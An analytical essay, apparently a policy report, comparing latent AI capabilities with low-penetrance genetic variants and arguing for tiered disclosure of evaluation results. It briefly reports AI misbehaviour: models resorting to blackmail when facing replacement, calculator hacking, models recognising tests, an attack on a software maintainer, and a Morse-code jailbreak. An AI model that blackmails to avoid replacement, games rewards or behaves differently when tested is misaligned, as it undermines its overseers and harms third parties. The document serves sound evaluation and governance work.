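| Number of copies | One person | Many copies, which can fail together | Same average, worse extremes |
| Recognising the test | Impossible | Possible | Clean results reassure less |
| Control of the surroundings | Carriers and doctors control a few modifiers | The developer controls many | Less serious while that control lasts |
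| Who suffers the harm | Mainly the carrier | Mainly other people | More serious |

### Conditions, groups and errors

Both kinds of positive result are conditional. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Nothing in a carrier corresponds to trying, so a model's propensity adds a step between capability and outcome that genetics lacks. In both fields, a positive result means little until someone states its conditions.

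The variant behind sickle-cell disease shows how much the conditions can matter. According to Ciesielski and colleagues, people with two copies are more likely to die young, but people with one copy are less likely to die young where malaria is common. Elsewhere, a single copy may make no difference to that risk unless the carrier has another harmful variant or, for example, exercises at high altitude. A single number could not describe the variant's effect, or the attack rate of Claude Mythos 5.1, which varied widely between tests.

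Unusual samples are harder to correct for in AI evaluations than in genetic studies. When a genetic study over-represents patients from a diabetes clinic, researchers can give them less weight because they are still part of the population. A contrived AI test may use conditions that no real user will ever create. If the test shares no conditions with ordinary use, reweighting its results cannot produce a rate for ordinary use.

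Modifiers can matter as much as the finding itself. A second variant protected all the healthy *GJB2* carriers, and an explicit ban prevented most of Mythos 5's attacks. A model's users are also modifiers. When volunteers attempt something dangerous with a model's help, Voudouris and colleagues expect the result to depend more on the volunteers, including their motivation and their knowledge of how to get around refusals, than on the model.

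A harmful variant can look harmless if the analysis leaves out a modifier, such as a second, normal copy of the gene. Databases list one variant in *FMR1*, a gene on the X chromosome, as likely benign. Ciesielski and colleagues report that it appeared 18,736 times in a large collection of DNA sequences, always in women with one copy of the variant and never in men or in women with two. They infer that it is probably lethal to almost everyone who lacks a normal copy of the gene. The variant also failed a quality check in a related dataset, so a sequencing error is another possible explanation.

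An AI model can look safe for the same reason. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the system's release.

In both fields, a small error near a threshold can change how a result is reported or acted on. Miscounting by one CAG repeat can change what a carrier is told, and a difference of a few points on a biology test could change whether a company publishes a model's weights. The AI thresholds are less settled, because companies set their own and OpenAI did not publish the one it used for gpt-oss. A genetics laboratory can at least check its repeat count against a reference sample.

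False positives are only partly alike in the two kinds of test. A second genetic test exposed the misread *HNF1A* variants, because a person either has the extra DNA letter or does not. But repeating a test on a fine-tuned model will confirm the skill even if the fine-tuning created it. The useful check is to find out how much training the original model needed to show the skill.

Ciesielski and colleagues also count healthy carriers as false positives when doctors use a variant to screen for disease. That usage mixes up misreadings, which a retest can correct, with true results that have low penetrance, which call for a better estimate of how often carriers develop the disease. AI evaluations have both problems. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* warns that a determined search for bad behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by searching the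 wrong kinds of input. Cases too rare to come up in practice are still good evidence of a capability.

### Retraining and copies

The variant a person inherited stays with them for life, although some cells add CAG repeats over time. A model's capabilities are much easier to change, in either direction. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight biological AI models whose developers had filtered the training data. The filtering was an effective safeguard, but fine-tuning might undo it. A negative result for such a model may therefore be out of date as soon as someone retrains it.

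This makes a latent capability more serious than a latent disease risk if the model's weights are public, because outsiders can keep adding to the model and nobody can recall it. It is less serious if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can repair the model and no one can do the same for carriers of a variant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, calls fast patching an underappreciated benefit, because hidden weaknesses have less time to accumulate when developers rebuild much of the technology every few months.

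The existence of many copies changes the risk in a way that an average conceals. Suppose that 1,000 unrelated carriers each have a 30% chance of falling ill. About 300 will, and the number will almost certainly be between 250 and 350. Now suppose that 1,000 copies of a model each have a 30% chance of failing, and that any two copies' failures have a correlation of ρ. The expected number of failures is still 300, but the typical spread around it is:

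standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

When 1,000 copies each have a 30% chance of failing, the standard deviation of the number that fail is about 14 if the copies fail independently and 146 if the correlation between any two is only 0.1. If the correlation is 1, there is a 30% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 70% chance that none do.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between failures near one for a fleet of agents built on the same model. A bank that used such a fleet should therefore add up the possible losses without assuming that some agents will do well while others fail. A correlation that high is too pessimistic for everyday use, where the copies are in different conversations and a rare trigger reaches few of them at once. It is more realistic when they all meet the same trigger,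 and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents with the same base model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs. A faulty update could also affect every copy. Employees can fall for the same fraud too, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that no single update changes how all of them think.

Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models often failed the same tests, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies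 behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. If that holds outside the simulation, buying from several suppliers will offer less protection as models improve.

Correlated behavior among copies of a model therefore makes the worst outcomes of a latent capability more serious, even if the average outcome is reassuring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that recorded incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. According to the report, the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. It also reports signs that the worst incidents are becoming more costly, which is compatible with a fall in incidents per unit of use.

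Researchers can put copies of the same model in the same situation 25 times and count what happens, but they can observe a carrier's life only once. The 32% risk by age 70 for people with 38 repeats is an average over carriers with different modifiers, and it may fit none of them well. A rate from repeated runs describes the specific model they tested, though only in that situation.

### Awareness, control and harm to others

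Counting the CAG repeats in a blood sample does not change their number, but a model that recognises a test may look safer or more dangerous than it is. If evaluators follow Järviniemi and colleagues and take bad behaviour seriously even in a simulation, a model's awareness of testing does little to weaken a bad result or to make a known latent capability more serious. It does make a failure to find such a capability less reassuring than a negative genetic test.

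The main difference that makes a latent capability less serious is that the developer controls the deployment context. A person with two copies of C282Y can change one important modifier by having blood removed. A developer can choose the users, limit the tools and filter the answers for every copy of the model at once. But safeguards leave the capability in place, so a low rate that depends on filters won't last if the filters are removed or stop working.

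A variant mainly threatens the person who has it, so they may decline to learn about it. Relatives have a claim too, as the English High Court recognised in the Huntington's case. With AI, most of the possible victims have no connection to the model. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had never agreed to take part in a test.

The probability of harm that justifies a precaution also falls as the number of potential victims rises. Suppose a precaution loses 1 unit of value when it is unnecessary and gains 9 when it is needed. It is then worth taking if the probability of harm is above 10%. If more potential victims raise the gain to 999 units, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A developer who bears the full loss from an unnecessary precaution, but would bear only part of the harm it prevents, will tend to set the threshold too high.

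A carrier of a disease variant may reasonably accept a small risk to her own health, but an AI company that accepts a small risk of disaster is mostly accepting it for other people. Insurance could correct this by charging developers for the harm they might do to others, but probably not for the largest disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will provide virtually no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

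### When attackers choose the conditions

All of this assumes that there is a rate to estimate, but an overall rate depends on the mix of queries, and an attacker chooses his own. Suppose 99% of queries produce a harmful answer one time in a million, 0.999% do so one time in 1,000, and the remaining 0.001% do so half the time. Random traffic then produces about 16 harmful answers per million queries. An attacker who discovers the last kind will use only that kind, so his rate will be about 30,000 times higher.

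Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make the strongest version of this objection, though about terrorism rather than AI. American officials had been estimating risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and a terrorist who reads the ranking. He avoids the top two because they may be well defended and the bottom two because they may not work, so he carries out the third. The two attacks that the experts rated most likely now have a probability of zero. In a reply to critics, Brown and Cox call such a judgement "strictly less accurate than a purely random guess".

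Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both.

An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should protect against B alone. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 60% chance he chooses B and a 40% chance he switches to A. Protecting against B alone then leaves 180,000 expected deaths, compared with 144,000 if the defender protects against both. If the attacker can also investigate A, the figures are 342,000 and 144,000. The defender cannot know which probabilities are right without knowing what the attacker will learn.

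These cases are invented and assume an unusually well-informed attacker, whereas many people who misuse AI will only copy a method they have read about. But *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports the same weakness in real tests, where a safeguard that stops nearly every fixed attack can fail in about one episode in three once the attacker adapts to it.

The best reply is to state a separate rate for each context and to treat the attacker as part of the context. Geneticists do something similar when they describe how a variant's effect changes with its environment, a relationship called a reaction norm. For an AI model, the rate is how often an attacker with a given skill, budget and kind of access would succeed. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against an attacker of this kind. Estimating this rate doesn't require forecasting whether anyone will attack, which is the least predictable part of the formula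 that Brown and Cox criticise.

This reply works well for ordinary users of a hosted chatbot, because the developer can sample their conversations. OpenAI's median forecast of common misbehaviour was off by a factor of only 1.5. The reply also works for attackers whose methods the testers can match or exceed, though only for a while.

Evidence of a model's propensities fails to predict its behavior when the context keeps changing, as when an attacker learns from each refusal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents that operate in the open and may meet any number of unknown agents. Their propensities shift with these surroundings, so evaluations based on past data can become outdated. A company that knows less about the conditions its agents will meet has to rely more on evidence of their capabilities.

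Evaluators also cannot combine the rates from separate contexts into an overall rate without knowing how common each context is. Attackers influence how common each one is, and nobody can measure this for downloaded models. Evaluators also don't know about some contexts, as was the case with requests in Morse code until someone tried them.

A decision can still be sound when no rate is available. Brown and Cox recommend the option whose worst expected outcome is least bad across all the probabilities that could be right. In their example, that option is protecting against both attacks, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000 whatever the attacker learns. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can use the same approach. She can't know how many people will try to misuse the model, but she can ask whether publication would still be acceptable if many skilled people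 tried.

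## What a developer should say about a latent capability

People outside an AI company can judge its decision to release a model only if they know what its tests found. But a full account may teach someone how to misuse the model, and the company can easily slant a brief one. The cases support disclosure in tiers, where the developer tells the public that the capability exists, how hard testers worked to bring it out and how likely it is to appear, and shares the details that would help an attacker only with regulators and outside evaluators.

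There are also good arguments for two simpler rules: publishing every positive result, or publishing only those the developer expects to matter in deployment. A good rule should give people results they can act on, give attackers little help and make it hard for the developer to understate a result.

### Publish every positive result

Much of the defence against misuse happens outside the AI company, which is the best reason for publishing everything. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use phishing as an example in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email can read like any other email, because the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write any emails. The people who run email scanners therefore have to stop phishing emails, and they need early warning of what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that computer-security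 experts generally think it better for everyone to have offensive capabilities than for only attackers to have them. Their argument tends to support publishing every test result, though they don't call for it.

A rule without exceptions also makes it harder for a developer to report only flattering results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites the drug company Merck as a warning. Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, which exposed many patients to heart risks.

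Full publication worked well for HAWK, which nobody had deployed. Publishing the December 2026 findings in full would be reckless because they affect cryptography in use, and an attacker might be able to use a published method before defenders had replaced the affected systems.

The rule also has a loophole, since a developer can avoid bad news by not looking hard for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company that builds the strongest hacking test it can may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that helps attackers, which gives it a reason not to find out. To close the loophole, developers would also have to publish negative results and say how hard they looked.

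### Publish only what is likely to matter in deployment

A result from a contrived test can alarm people about something that will never affect them. In an Anthropic study, models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement in an invented scenario. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, who wrote that Anthropic had said "front-and-centre" that the result came from stress-testing and did not represent normal use. He argued that researchers were not necessarily to blame when people misread the result. If clear labels don't prevent misreading, a developer might reasonably publish only the findings that are relevant to real use, much as the ACMG tells laboratories not to report variants of low or unknown penetrance.

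The principle behind this rule comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying the context. Cohere (2025), which sells AI models to businesses, applies a similar idea in its safety framework and concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". It thinks people are unlikely to use its models to write malware in a business setting, because employers control what their staff do, and says the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. But this principle concerns which risks to assess. Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Cohere argues that a developer should withhold a finding, and Cohere promises to publish its evaluation results.

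The problem with the rule is that developers are poor at predicting what will matter. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as OpenAI had forecast. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* argues that common prompting techniques, the way people build software around models, and bugs in that software create, in real use, many of the bizarre situations that critics dismiss as unrealistic in tests.

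What is "observable today" also changes quickly. In February 2025, Cohere objected that research on biological risks did not systematically compare models with the internet. By 2026, CSIS could report one such comparison, the study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus.

The rule also makes the developer the judge of its own results, since the developer produces the forecast, has the data behind it and benefits if a finding seems irrelevant. The rule does little to hinder attackers, because findings are selected by how likely they are to matter and not by how dangerous the details are. The developer may end up publishing the finding that an attacker can use most easily.

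*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that it sometimes makes sense to build protections into the model itself. The people who design those protections need to know about a capability before anyone can say how customers will use the model.

### Publish in tiers

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for tiered disclosure. When details are too dangerous to publish, developers would give government AI institutes their full methods and results, including results for a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The institutes would then write public summaries. At a minimum, the public would learn whether the model had crossed certain capability thresholds.

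Bowen and colleagues tested four older models to show why results are necessary both with and without safeguards. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with about 400 chemistry questions mild enough for the models to answer. They then made 39 dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Complied with dangerous requests |
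|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o when judged by knowledge alone, but as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro when judged by refusals alone. Together, these results show that o1's safety depended on its refusals, so its developer had particular reason to protect the weights and prevent malicious retraining. The compliance rates are rough estimates because they are based on only 39 requests.

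Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold gives the public too little information. If the threshold is 60%, models that score 5% and 59% get the same report. A secret threshold, like the one for gpt-oss, makes the report even less informative. The better solution in *STREAM (ChemBio)* is to publish everything except the hazardous details, give those details to an independent body, and print that body's statement about them in the model report.

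Regulators can use the details to restrict a model, but they can't repair the software it attacks. The people who can repair it should therefore get the details before the public does. Anthropic did this when it sent its attack to HAWK's designers a month before publication. But each additional recipient could leak the details. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of disclosure to outside evaluators. It acknowledges that sharing internal test results helps them verify a company's claims but increases security risks and the company's workload.

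Even with tiers, a developer can play down a result if it controls what the public sees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a framework in which the company aims to inform governments about critical capabilities but decides for itself what to tell them, and does not commit to publishing evaluation reports.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter terms for independent evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

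Current practice does not yet meet this standard. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Their report is detailed, but OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings and disclose only the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but readers could wrongly conclude from such a limited disclosure that the review found no problems.

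Tiers are therefore the best of the three rules if someone other than the developer controls the public summary. The existence of a serious capability should be public by default, and the developer should have to justify each detail it withholds. Even very sensitive findings can be disclosed this way. In December 2026, for example, the American agencies urged operators to move to newer cryptography but did not describe the attacks.

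### Why the right not to know does not justify silence

In medical ethics, the right not to know lets a patient refuse to learn a test result about her own future. It doesn't justify a developer's silence about a latent capability, because the developer already knows the result and would be withholding it from other people, who never refused it.

Confidentiality is a closer parallel. In the English Huntington's case, the father had a strong claim to confidentiality because the diagnosis was about his own body, yet the trust still had to weigh his daughter's interest in knowing. A company has a weaker claim because its test result is about a product. It can withhold any trade secrets and dangerous details and still tell people that the product could harm them.

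Some people at risk would rather not hear about dangerous AI, and they can ignore a published report more easily than a relative can ignore a letter from a clinic. Those who want to know can often act on the information. A software maintainer can check strangers' contributions more carefully, and a hospital can update old systems. If people at risk could do nothing, the case for telling them would be weaker, but a regulator could still restrict the model.

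The right not to know also does not justify a developer's choice not to test, because the people its model puts at risk have not agreed to go without the information.

### What a good statement contains

The following list builds on *STREAM (ChemBio)* and adds points from the cases, such as whether the test itself taught the skill.

1. What the testers found, and how hard they worked to find it. The developer should identify the exact version tested and say whether customers use the same one. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documents of 13 providers and found none that let a reader fully trace a published evaluation to the system in use. The developer should also explain what kind of test it ran. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, some assessments only compare a new model with an earlier one, while others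 have novices attempt a simulation of the dangerous task.
2. Whether the test may have taught the skill. One way to check is to give a weaker model the same training and see how much it improves.
3. The conditions under which the capability appears and does not appear, with and without safeguards. A low score should come with the number of refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.
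4. An estimated rate for each deployment context, with its margin of error and source. If nobody has measured a rate, the developer should say so.
5. What the estimate leaves out, such as certain customers, new tools or attackers who learn from failure.
6. The safeguards that keep the rate low, and how much time testers spent trying to get past them.
7. What would lead to a revised report. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers for a new review that would also work here, including a major rise in capability, access to more tools, a change in monitoring, a serious incident or the failure of a safeguard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that developers publish in advance what evidence would indicate a much higher risk than expected, though they may revise their interpretation later.
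8. What the developer withheld, who has it and whether it would change the conclusions. An independent recipient should answer the last point.

### Two statements about the same result

The company Northfield, its model Alder and all the figures in both statements are invented.

> *Specimen statement: Alder's hacking ability*
>
> Northfield tested the version of Alder that customers use on 200 tasks, each requiring it to exploit a known flaw in old software. With a command line, Alder solved 2 tasks with all safeguards on (1%, margin of error 0.3% to 4%) and 18 with its refusals and filters removed (9%, 6% to 14%). After further training on 400 worked examples, it solved 62 (31%, 25% to 38%). Without a command line, the trained version solved 8 (4%, 2% to 8%). The training may have taught Alder part of this skill, because an older, weaker model improved from 1% to 12% after the same training.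 Northfield also replayed 500,000 recent chats, and 6 of Alder's replies contained a working attack. That is 12 per million replies (4 to 26), or about 600 a day at the current 50 million replies a day. In a separate trial, 3 of 20 hired experts obtained a working attack from the public chatbot within 40 hours (15%, 5% to 36%). The chat estimate excludes conversations with attached files. Northfield has no estimate for businesses that connect Alder to their own tools, attackers who share methods, or anyone who steals the model's weights. The chat and expert results depend on Alder's refusals, an automatic filter and Northfield's power to suspend accounts. Northfield will repeat the tests within six months, or sooner if it adds a tool, lets customers retrain Alder or confirms a serious case of misuse. Northfield has withheld the training examples and the prompts that got past the filter. The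 national AI security institute has both and states that they do not change these conclusions.

> *Misleading statement about the same result*
>
> Northfield tested Alder rigorously for hacking ability. Alder solved only 1% of tasks in standard testing, and only about 0.001% of its replies in ordinary chats could help an attacker. Alder scored higher only under artificial laboratory conditions that do not reflect real-world use. Independent experts have reviewed the results, and Northfield will continue to monitor Alder closely.

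Both figures in the misleading statement are accurate, but the 1% depends on safeguards that the statement doesn't mention. Anyone who got past them would have a model that solves 9% of the tasks, or 31% after training. Meta was similarly vague about its tests for weapons risks from Llama 3.1. According to Bowen and colleagues, its public account was a single sentence, which said that the company had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off.

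Alder writes 50 million replies a day, so even a rate of 0.001% matters: the margin of error runs from about 200 working attacks a day to 1,300. The percentage also describes ordinary users, whereas a determined attacker keeps trying until something works. The misleading statement omits the trial with hired experts, which is a better guide to that risk.

Calling the test conditions "artificial laboratory conditions" dismisses the higher scores without explaining them. Programmers ordinarily use a command line, and removing the safeguards imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights. But Northfield has a good reason to be cautious about the 31%, because the weaker model gained 11 percentage points from the same training. The specimen gives that reason, which also makes it fairer to Northfield than a headline saying Alder can solve 31% of hacking tasks.

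"Independent experts have reviewed the results" leaves out who the experts were, what they saw and what they concluded. They might have read only a summary, or disagreed with what they read. The specimen names the institute that has the withheld material and gives its opinion, so a journalist or a customer could check with the institute.

Outsiders could not check whether Northfield had kept the promise to "monitor Alder closely". Under the specimen, they could see that Northfield had broken its word if it gave Alder a new tool and published no new results.
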